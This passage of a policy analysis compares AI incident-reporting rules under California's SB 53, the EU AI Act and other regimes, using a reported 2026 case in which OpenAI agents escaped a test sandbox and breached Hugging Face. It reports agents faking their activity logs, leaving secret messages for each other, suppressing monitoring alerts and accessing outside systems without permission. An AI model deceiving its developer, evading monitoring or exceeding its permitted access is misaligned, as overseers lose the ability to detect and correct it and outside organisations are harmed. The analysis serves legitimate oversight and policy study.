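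Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible. Hugging Face told law enforcement and published an account on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own.

### Applying California's four categories

The weight-security category doesn't fit these incidents because nobody has reported that the models copied or altered a frontier model's weights. Even if the models had copied their own weights to an outside server, SB 53 would have required a report only if someone had died or been injured as a result.

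OpenAI clearly lost control of its models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI in November notes that the company says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But the loss-of-control category also requires death or bodily injury, so hundreds of agents could attack another company for days without the developer having to report it.

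Whether the catastrophic-harm category applies depends on what "harm" means. If the harm has to exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion, the intrusion was far too small. If any harm from a catastrophic risk is enough, Hugging Face's losses might count, however modest, because models acting without human supervision carried out a cyberattack, a kind of conduct SB 53 lists.

OpenAI would still have a good argument that the risk was not catastrophic. The risk is catastrophic only if an attack causing more than $1 billion in damage was foreseeable and material. The Attorney General calls the intrusion "entirely foreseeable" and argues that a future loss of control could endanger almost anything connected to the internet. But a developer could foresee that models might attack somebody without foreseeing damage on that scale from models looking for test answers.

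The remaining category, deception, is the only one that requires no harm. In July, Arnold and Llerena found it uncertain whether the intrusion met several of the category's conditions. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the event "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local's coverage of the hearing doesn't include an explanation from him of which condition was missing.

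The Assembly's background paper for the same hearing summarised SB 53 as requiring reports of incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, leaving out the deception category. The omission doesn't show that the Office overlooked the category too, but legislators who relied on the paper would have thought the answer was obvious.

### Evidence that the agents hid their activity

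Arnold and Llerena pointed out in July that public accounts of the intrusion didn't reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent review. Mission Local reports that the review found the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, both of which bear on deception.

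The review makes it considerably more plausible that the deception category applies. Faking a log is deceptive by almost any definition, and the people most likely to be misled were OpenAI's own staff. Using stolen passwords would mainly have deceived Hugging Face, which doesn't count toward this category.

It is less certain that the agents did this "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer. Avoiding detection is the most obvious reason to fake a log, but an agent that had cheated on a test might also do it to make its solution look honest. That would mislead OpenAI about a score and weaken its monitoring only as a side effect. The reviewers couldn't fully settle this because they had agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

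SB 53's exemption for tests probably doesn't apply to the evaluation OpenAI was running, because the exemption covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding this kind of evaluation.

The hardest condition is still whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". According to the California State Assembly, Hugging Face thought most skilled hackers could use the techniques, although the models found weaknesses much faster than any human could. One could therefore argue that the intrusion revealed little about the danger of a billion-dollar attack.

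However, the condition concerns how the models deceived their developer, so their hacking skill is only part of the question. If a developer can't trust its own records, it may not discover the next attack until a victim reports it, which would give a more destructive attack longer to spread. This seems a good reason to think the concealment increased the risk, or at least showed that it was higher than OpenAI had believed. Whether the increase was "material" depends on a baseline that SB 53 doesn't specify.

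OpenAI could still reasonably argue that it didn't have to report. But the claim that the event clearly fell below the threshold is harder to defend now than it was on 10 August, before the review came out. The Office has given no public sign of reconsidering. Its later statement to Mission Local defended SB 53's limited scope in general terms.

A clearer test of the category may come soon. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the Attorney General also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents in use inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That ability alone is not an incident, but if an agent used it deceptively during ordinary work, the exemption for tests would not apply, and the dispute would mostly be about catastrophic risk.

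### Applying the EU definition

The intrusion doesn't clearly meet the EU's definition of a serious incident either. No deaths or injuries were reported. A platform for sharing AI models is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion, so any disruption was probably not irreversible. The remaining categories are harm to property and infringements of fundamental rights.

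The European Commission's draft test for property damage depends mainly on whether the damage leaves a thing unfit for use. That is easier to judge for a broken machine than for a hacked server, which usually works again once engineers have wiped and rebuilt it. The greatest cost may be the engineers' time, which is not obviously property damage. The draft is also only a guide here, because it doesn't cover general-purpose models.

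The argument from fundamental rights depends on whether the models read personal data without permission. That could infringe EU data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right. In July, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the intruders had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. Under the plain wording of the Act, the data of a few people might be enough, but the Commission's draft would require large-scale interference with rights.

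The voluntary Code of Practice fits better because it has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, and breaking into another company's production systems is a cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense of the phrase. OpenAI could still have argued that a breach counts only if it also causes one of the Act's four harms.

Another objection is that the Act may not apply to the test at all. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI hadn't planned for its models to leave the laboratory.

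The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association for smaller technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so its provider had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. For that model, this seems the stronger argument. OpenAI might reply that it was testing a version without the usual filters, which customers couldn't buy. But if that exempted the test, a provider could avoid these duties by changing a few settings each time. Küsters' objection would be much harder to answer if only the unreleased model had been involved.

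OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, and Bastians and Herbosch think the law required it to. The report itself doesn't prove that, because a cautious company may report an event the law doesn't cover. No public ruling from the Commission has settled the question either.

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, described the requests as enforcement of the Act and said they covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. So the EU had a report and could request more information, even though its definition was not clearly met.

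### Other incidents in 2026

The table lists five other incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

| Incident | What happened | How the public learned of it | Known report to the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| German website, May | OpenAI's agents took over a dormant wiki and used it to exchange messages | Reuters linked it to OpenAI | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems, May | OpenAI's agents targeted an online software registry | Independent researchers | No formal report by mid-September |
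| GitHub post, disclosed in July | An unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI | None known |
| Three organisations, disclosed in July | Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to their systems during tests | Anthropic | None known |
| Meta, disclosed after the Hugging Face intrusion | Meta's AI gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems | Meta | None known |

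None of these incidents caused a reported injury, so deception was again the only SB 53 category that could easily apply. Mission Local reports that the law didn't cover the German website or the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. The California State Assembly says Anthropic's models reached the internet inadvertently, through a badly configured test environment. A model that enters three organisations' systems because of its developer's mistake, without deceiving the developer, can fall outside every category.

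Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German website incident to the EU. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but wouldn't say when. Later in September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The two outlets may be counting different documents as a report, but neither explains the discrepancy.

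The RubyGems case is better documented. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the event and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. The researchers who revealed the event say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says the agents performed harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it couldn't confirm the more serious allegation. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. This is plausible, but if OpenAI's description is right, even a broad interpretation might not require a report.

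The Code of Practice also leaves a gap, because Meta declined to sign it and so never committed to its separate category for cybersecurity breaches. Anthropic signed it in 2025.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents. The state's emergency agency had found that SB 53 didn't require a report, but that finding didn't prevent the suit, because the complaint's title page cites two much older laws.

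The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising constant oversight and secure test environments while ignoring its own policies. The second is the law of public nuisance, which lets officials act against conditions that endanger a community, such as a factory polluting a river. The alleged nuisance here is the danger to everyone who depends on computers connected to the internet.

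*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order to stop the unfair practices, the return of money that people lost, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant found responsible would owe $200,000, but the total could be far larger if it counted every customer who saw a misleading promise.

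OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published, and says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

The case shows that a state can take enforcement action without an incident report if it learns of the event another way. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, after OpenAI and Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the event. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that his office sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, at the end of September.

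The investigation produced at least one important fact that California's reporting rules had not. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered the subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If the allegations are true, officials get information more slowly through subpoenas than through reports, even when they know which company to ask.

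A lawsuit about misleading promises also depends on what the company has promised. A developer that never claimed to supervise its tests would be harder to sue for deception, although the nuisance claim might still succeed. A reporting duty, by contrast, applies regardless of what the company has told the public.

### Unknown incidents and the value of a report

The incidents of 2026 show that California's reporting trigger can miss events that bear directly on catastrophic risk. Models attacked outside organisations without being instructed to, and in one case hid some of what they had done. Under the Office's interpretation, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state.

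The known incidents don't show how many similar events remain unknown. The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI alone and, depending on how it counted, could include both serious intrusions and agents that briefly ignored an instruction. KQED warned in July that silence from other developers didn't mean they had nothing to disclose. Anthropic found its three incidents only when it reviewed its past tests after OpenAI's announcement. A company may therefore have no known incidents because its models are safer or because it hasn't checked.

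SB 53's confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether its definition caught the incidents of 2026. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of the incidents it reviews, but only from January 2027. Even then, if the summaries cover few incidents, it could be because few happened, few met the definition, or developers didn't report them.

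A report also might not have prevented anything. A report on the Hugging Face intrusion itself would have come too late, because OpenAI says it discovered its role only after the attack. OpenAI made its public announcement eight days after the last recorded actions, sooner than SB 53 would have required, although Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion by then.

Earlier warnings might have been more useful. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, about two months before the intrusion, and the incidents involving the German website and RubyGems happened in the same month. If a near-miss rule had required OpenAI to report the activity within 15 days, the state could have known by mid-June and perhaps asked how the company was securing its tests. But OpenAI may not have understood then what the activity meant. The Office also has no power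 under SB 53 to stop a test, so OpenAI would still have had to decide whether to act on what it had detected.

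## What other industries show about reporting thresholds

A lower reporting threshold could give California earlier warnings, or it could overwhelm the Office of Emergency Services with reports it can't use. The record in AI is too short to show which is more likely. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that mature high-risk industries systematically watch for near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

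In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim examined nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe reporting systems along seven dimensions. One is the threshold, meaning how close an event must come to harm to be reportable. The others are the system's goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, whether reporting is mandatory, how anonymous it is, and what happens after a report. The other six affect how low the threshold can go before companies stop cooperating or the recipient gets more reports than it can handle.

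### Aviation

Aviation also defines severe harm differently for planning and for reporting. Under US guidance for large aircraft, designers should show that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft would happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Reporting begins at a far lower level of harm. Federal rules require an aircraft's operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, if anyone dies or is seriously injured or if the aircraft suffers substantial damage. Unlike SB 53, the rules define a serious injury. The definition includes injuries that require more than 48 hours in hospital and most broken bones, but not a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose.

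Operators must also report some events that hurt nobody, such as a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, or a pilot becoming too ill to fly. The rules list these near misses by name, so the operator doesn't have to judge how close the aircraft came to crashing.

Most other near misses go to a voluntary channel, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, pays for ASRS, but NASA runs it. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally won't fine a pilot or suspend a licence over an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to ASRS within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

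The table applies Wei and Heim's dimensions to both aviation systems and to SB 53.

| Dimension | NTSB accident reports | ASRS | SB 53 incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning | Learning and accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Aircraft operators to an investigator | Pilots, controllers and other staff to NASA | Developers, and optionally the public, to an emergency agency |
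| Type of incident | Safety | Safety | Safety and security |
| Closeness to harm | Actual harm and listed near misses | Near misses and hazards | Actual harm, plus some deception by models |
| Enforcement | Mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open | Confidential, with names removed | Exempt from public records law |
| What follows | Investigation and a public report | Safety alerts and a public database | Official review and anonymised summaries |

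Wei and Heim report that ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, an average of over 40,000 a year. The NTSB records a little over 1,000 civil aviation accidents in a typical recent year, mostly in small private aircraft. ASRS, which is voluntary, therefore receives dozens of reports for every accident the NTSB records, though several people may report the same event.

An accident in December 1974 shows what such reports are for. A TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned other airlines. The FAA launched ASRS the following year.

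Reports of small failures can also reveal mistakes in a safety plan. Imagine an aircraft that would crash only if two independent valves failed in the same hour. If each valve fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of a crash is one in 10 billion per hour, within the design standard of one in a billion. If reports show that each valve actually fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance rises to one in 100 million, ten times what the standard allows. The regulator can then order new valves before anyone is hurt. An AI developer might similarly assume in its safety plan that a monitoring tool misses one dangerous action in 1,000, and near-miss reports could show that it misses one in 50.

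ASRS's design alone does not explain its success. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the model and also asked NASA to run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads took part, and some of those left because they thought the system was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to take part. Competition discourages them from sharing technical details, and the AI industry has almost no labour unions, which help run another of aviation's voluntary programmes.

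### Nuclear power

The nuclear industry relies much more on mandatory reporting, with a threshold well below actual harm. An American plant must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about a declared emergency within an hour, and about most unplanned automatic shutdowns of a running reactor within four hours. It has eight hours to report any condition that "could have prevented" certain safety systems from working, such as those that remove heat from the reactor. A detailed written report is due within 60 days.

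Under the eight-hour rule, which covers near misses, the plant's engineers only have to decide whether a particular safety function could have failed. The NRC estimates how close the plant came to a meltdown. Its analysts take what went wrong as given and use the usual failure rates of the other equipment to calculate the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged. The NRC calls the event a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. For example, if a plant lost all its cooling except for one pump, and that pump fails once in every 500 times it is needed, the event would be a significant precursor even if the pump worked.

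This sorting keeps the workload manageable. The country has just over 90 reactors, which together send the NRC a few hundred written reports a year. About ten of the events in a typical recent year turn out to be precursors, and significant precursors are years apart.

Under California's deception category, a developer has to judge the catastrophic risk before it knows whether it must report. A nuclear-style rule would require the developer to report that a model had disabled its monitoring, and the state would estimate how that affected the risk of a catastrophe. Supporters of narrow triggers are right that companies can't apply a speculative test consistently, but the nuclear rules suggest that a regulator can collect reports of near misses without imposing such a test.

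Incident reports help prevent accidents only if other operators learn from them. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and operators there made the same mistake. That reactor was near full power, and about half its core melted. The industry and the NRC had known about the first event but hadn't made sure that operators elsewhere learned from it.

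Regulators also use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale to explain to the public how serious an event was. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island was a 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were 7s. A near miss that leaves a power plant with no remaining safety provisions can reach level 3, while an event that moderately overexposes a worker to radiation may be only a 2. The OECD's vocabulary for AI, by contrast, places every near miss below every incident that did harm.

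### Missing reports and unknown rates

An authority sees only the events that somebody notices and reports, whatever the threshold. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues reviewed studies of reporting systems in public health, transport and digital safety and compared the design of 11 systems. They found that voluntary systems may miss many events even if the people who report have legal protection. They propose requiring reports from the main AI developers and accepting voluntary ones from users and from companies that build on the developers' models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already combines mandatory and voluntary reporting for medical devices. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that about 90% of the reports in one of the FDA's main databases come from manufacturers that are legally required to file them.

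Companies can also avoid mandatory reporting when the rules are loosely worded. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers responded when federal rules were unclear about which safety-defect documents they had to hand over. Some denied that a defect existed or that it affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the problem it had denied. Several states once exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. These cases suggest that a loosely worded trigger might bring in few reports even if its threshold is low.

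Fear of being sued also discourages reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. SB 53 keeps reports out of public records requests, but it has no equivalent of the FAA's promise not to punish pilots. Such a promise is harder to offer because SB 53 pursues both learning and accountability. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both, because people share mistakes less freely with someone who might fine them. Aviation uses separate channels for the two goals, and California could similarly reserve its fines for grave events while protecting voluntary reports of near misses.

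Even with a complete set of reports, an authority couldn't tell how dangerous a product is. Gailmard and colleagues warn that policymakers also need to know how widely people use a model. For example, one developer's agents might leave their permitted environments 40 times in 10 million hours of operation, and another's might do so 10 times in 500,000 hours. The first developer would send in four times as many reports, but its rate would be 4 escapes per million hours, compared with 20 for the second. SB 53's incident form doesn't require hours of operation or any other measure of use, so the state couldn't compare these rates from the reports alone.

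In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show that raw incident counts can mislead. They searched a public incident database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries described large groups of users, so they estimated that the 12 entries covered between about 10,000 and 110,000 conversations. Most of the apparent increase in conversations could come from a few entries that grouped many cases together, though the number of conversations about suicide may also have grown. They recommend estimating harm and use separately before deciding whether a problem is getting worse.

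### How many reports are too many?

Because too many reports could overload the receiving agency, Gailmard and colleagues recommend that mandatory reporting begin with a narrow list of severe events and expand as the agency gains capacity, as the FDA did with Sentinel, its system for monitoring the safety of medical products. Voluntary reports would cover lesser harms. Their examples of severe events include security breaches and "emergent malicious behavior", neither of which has to injure anybody, so even this narrow list would cover thefts of model weights that SB 53 leaves out.

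*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that preceded SB 53, calls adverse event reporting a "critical first step" towards assessing the costs and benefits of regulation with real data. It leaves four choices to policymakers: which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. On who reports, it similarly advises weighing how reliable the reports would be against the resources needed to process them. SB 53 partly follows this logic, since the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but is not required to review the public's.

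A low threshold would bring in more reports. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI followed that ratio, an authority that would otherwise receive two reports of harm a year might receive 600 reports of near misses. A small office could read that many reports but would struggle to investigate them all. If about one in 30 deserved close study, roughly the proportion in the nuclear industry, the office would have 20 to investigate.

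How the authority sorts the reports it receives therefore matters a great deal. In the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, Ziosi and her co-authors list this sorting among the early decisions that will affect how California manages AI risk for years. They expect serious incidents to become more frequent as models improve, and say the state will need to ensure it gets enough information about them. A workable method, borrowed from nuclear power, would be to count the safeguards that still held. An analyst could file the report to study trends later if an agent got past one of four controls, but somebody would call the company that day if only one had held.

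The bigger burden may fall on the companies. Sidhu and colleagues note that automated monitoring produces large numbers of alerts, which staff must check for false alarms before deciding what to report. Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. In one study of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, spread across 22 agencies, so a company may spend more time reporting one event repeatedly than reporting several events once each.

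### Where the comparison weakens

Nuclear engineers can estimate how close a stuck valve came to causing a meltdown because they know the physical steps in between and have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. AI has had few disasters, and there is no agreed account of the steps that lead to one. Sidhu and colleagues list reconciling categories of future risk with records of past incidents as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, a state office that took over estimating catastrophic risk would often be guessing too, although it could compare reports from several companies.

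AI also lacks aviation's specialist investigators. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) contrasts the NTSB's detailed public record with AI incident databases, which cover many industries without comparable investigations. A database entry may establish that a chatbot gave dangerous advice without explaining why, so other developers don't know what to fix.

Some AI failures may have little to do with catastrophe. Hoefer reports that an Anthropic model, unable to load a practice copy of a US government form during a test, found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. This could be a clumsy attempt to finish a task, which better instructions would prevent, or an early sign that the model tends to ignore boundaries, which would be dangerous in a more capable agent. A catastrophe might also happen without any small failures first. Someone planning a chemical attack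 could ask a model a series of ordinary-looking questions, and no safeguard would register a near miss.

The oil industry learned that small harms can be a poor guide to large ones. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and an independent panel later found that BP had mistaken its improving rate of personal injuries for evidence that its refineries were operating safely. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions. Similarly, regulators could use reports of biased hiring tools or bad medical advice to deal with those problems, but would learn little from them about the risk of a model escaping its developer's control, for which failed safeguards are a better warning.

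Anonymity is also harder to protect when a law covers few companies. ASRS can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but Mengesha and colleagues observe that the California and New York laws apply to only a handful of developers. An anonymised account of an unreleased model attacking a software registry might immediately identify its developer. That weakens the case for copying ASRS at company level. Having few companies is less of an obstacle to mandatory reporting. The NRC also oversees a limited number of operators, and stations its own inspectors at their plants.

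California could instead invite confidential reports from individual engineers, as ASRS does from pilots. There are far more engineers than companies. An engineer who saw a model disable its monitoring could report it even if a manager decided the event fell below the threshold.

A handful of developers also can't see everything that happens once others use their models. Matias and Zhang write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. Users may not know which model an agent runs on or where to report a problem. The full version of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a European survey of consumers who had problems with products, in which 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only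 10% told a public authority. If AI users behave the same way, the first company to hear about a dangerous agent will often have no duty to report it under SB 53.

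## What a developer must do under both sets of definitions

A company that sells a frontier model in both California and Europe has to classify every serious event under at least two sets of rules. New York and Illinois will add shorter deadlines from January 2027.

The table shows what a hypothetical company would have to do about six events. The company has annual revenue above $500 million and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It sells a chatbot and an AI agent based on its own frontier model, and sells employers a hiring tool built on the same model. Any harm occurs in the EU, but SB 53's definitions don't depend on where people are hurt.

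| Event | Within the planning threshold? | Report to California? | Report to the EU? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the model's weights and nobody is hurt | SB 53: yes, because of what thieves could do next. EU: yes | No | AI Office, within 5 days under the Code | Whether theft alone is a serious incident under the AI Act |
| An unsupervised agent hacks a shipping company and causes $400 million in damage | SB 53: only if damage above $1 billion was foreseeable. EU: probably | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, but only if smaller harms count | AI Office, within 5 days | What "harm" means in SB 53 |
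| A robot run by the model ignores a stop command and breaks a technician's hand | Neither, at this scale | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | AI Office, within 15 days | What counts as a loss of control |
| An agent in internal use fakes log entries to get past monitoring | Both | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not | How much the episode changes the risk |
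| The hiring tool unlawfully rejects candidates because of their ethnicity | SB 53: no. EU: yes, under the high-risk rules once they apply | No | AI Office, within 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread | Whether a duty exists before December 2027 |
| Police stop a user who was making a nerve agent with the model's help | Both | No | No | Whether other laws require a report |

### Why the answers differ

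The company's duty to report the stolen weights to the EU comes mainly from the Code, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. The Code's glossary defines exfiltration to include "access" to weights as well as their transfer, so opening the files without copying them might also count. But the glossary also gives the AI Act's definitions priority over any competing reading, which helps a company argue that a theft is a serious incident only if it causes one of the Act's four harms. A cautious signatory would still report the theft.

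The size of an actual loss doesn't determine whether a developer should have planned for a larger one. If the agent in the $400 million attack could just as easily have attacked three shipping companies through a shared supplier, the damage might have been $1.2 billion, and the developer should have planned for that risk. In the EU, the reporting deadline depends on the kind of harm, not the amount. The Code allows five days to report a serious cyberattack, but only two if the attack also caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a port.

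The technician's broken hand is reportable almost everywhere. A bruise might still be reportable in California, but it wouldn't meet the EU's test of serious harm to health. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concludes that no US state law covers as many models, risks or kinds of harm as the EU's rules do. That is right overall, but California may require developers to report a minor injury after a loss of control or a harmless act of deception, and the EU may not.

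The hiring tool is the most complicated case because of its dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a tool already on the market before 2 December 2027 will come under the high-risk rules only if the company substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but the company could sell today's version to private employers for years without having to report discrimination under Article 73.

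The company may have to report anyway, because it provides the underlying model. The reporting duty in Article 55 already applies, and the Code gives signatories 15 days to report infringements of fundamental rights. If the model's biased output led to the rejections, it seems the company must report now. A competitor that licensed the model would have no such duty, although the company that supplied it might.

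The nerve-agent plot has by far the greatest potential for harm. Both laws require the company to plan for it, but neither requires a report, because the police arrived in time. The company can still call the police, and it would be reckless not to if it found the plot first. From January 2027, the company will have to report the broken hand to three states and the EU.

### What starts each clock

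SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. The law doesn't specify whether that means the day an engineer notices the event or the day a lawyer concludes that it meets the definition. The two dates will be close together for the broken hand but could be weeks apart for the faked log entries, because someone has to judge whether the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

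Under New York's law, according to the risk-management publisher IRMI, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't extend the deadline by delaying its legal analysis.

Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. When the bill passed the Illinois House, the television station WAND reported that the 72 hours start when a company learns of the incident.

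All three states require developers to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police or a fire department, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In California, it is safer to give this warning and also file the 15-day report. The 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which a developer could read to mean that the warning replaces the report.

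Signatories of the EU's Code have two, five, 10 or 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm; the limit for a death is 10 days. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after it hears about the event. In July 2026, for example, the public knew about the attack on Hugging Face before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

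This could reward a company for not looking for incidents, so the Code also requires signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell customers and other outsiders how to report problems. Signatories must also report when they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused the harm. SB 53 has no comparable list of sources to review.

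Under Article 73, which will cover the hiring tool, the provider's 15 days to report an incident start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the employer. If the employer discovers the discrimination and takes two weeks to tell the provider, most of the 15 days may already have passed. Providers would be wise to require prompt notice in their contracts.

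The EU AI Act also prohibits a provider investigating an incident from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it has told the authorities first. An engineer who corrected the biased setting without first telling the authorities could therefore put the provider in breach of the Act, even if the correction removed the bias.

Suppose the company learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that its robot has broken the technician's hand and that its model was responsible. It must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, and to California and the EU by Tuesday 16 March. If the robot is still moving and could kill someone, the company must also warn an appropriate authority by Tuesday 2 March.

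California requires no follow-up to the initial report, though the developer may choose to amend it. Under the Code, a signatory must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days. It must also keep its records for at least five years. The root cause analysis can wait for a later report, which makes the short deadlines more manageable.

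### Penalties and enforcement

California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but only large frontier developers face a civil penalty under SB 53 for failing to do so. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A frontier start-up with $100 million in revenue that hid an injury would be breaking the law without risking an SB 53 fine. The Attorney General might still sue it under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

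In New York and Illinois, a developer's first violation can cost it as much as $1 million, and each later one as much as $3 million. Each state's attorney general enforces its law, and private individuals cannot sue under either law. If a large developer had to report an incident to all three states and reported it to none of them, the maximum total penalty would be $3 million. A second unreported incident could add up to $7 million.

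The EU's maximum fines are much larger. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. From 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can also request information, demand access to a model and order a recall.

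These fines are for breaking the Act, not the Code. To fine a signatory that took eight days to report stolen weights, the Commission would have to show that the Act itself required a report. The delay would, however, weaken the company's claim that it complies with the Act by following the Code.

For high-risk systems, each EU country sets its own penalties within the Act's limits, and national authorities handle most enforcement. But the AI Office will supervise the hypothetical company's hiring tool, because the company built the tool on its own model.

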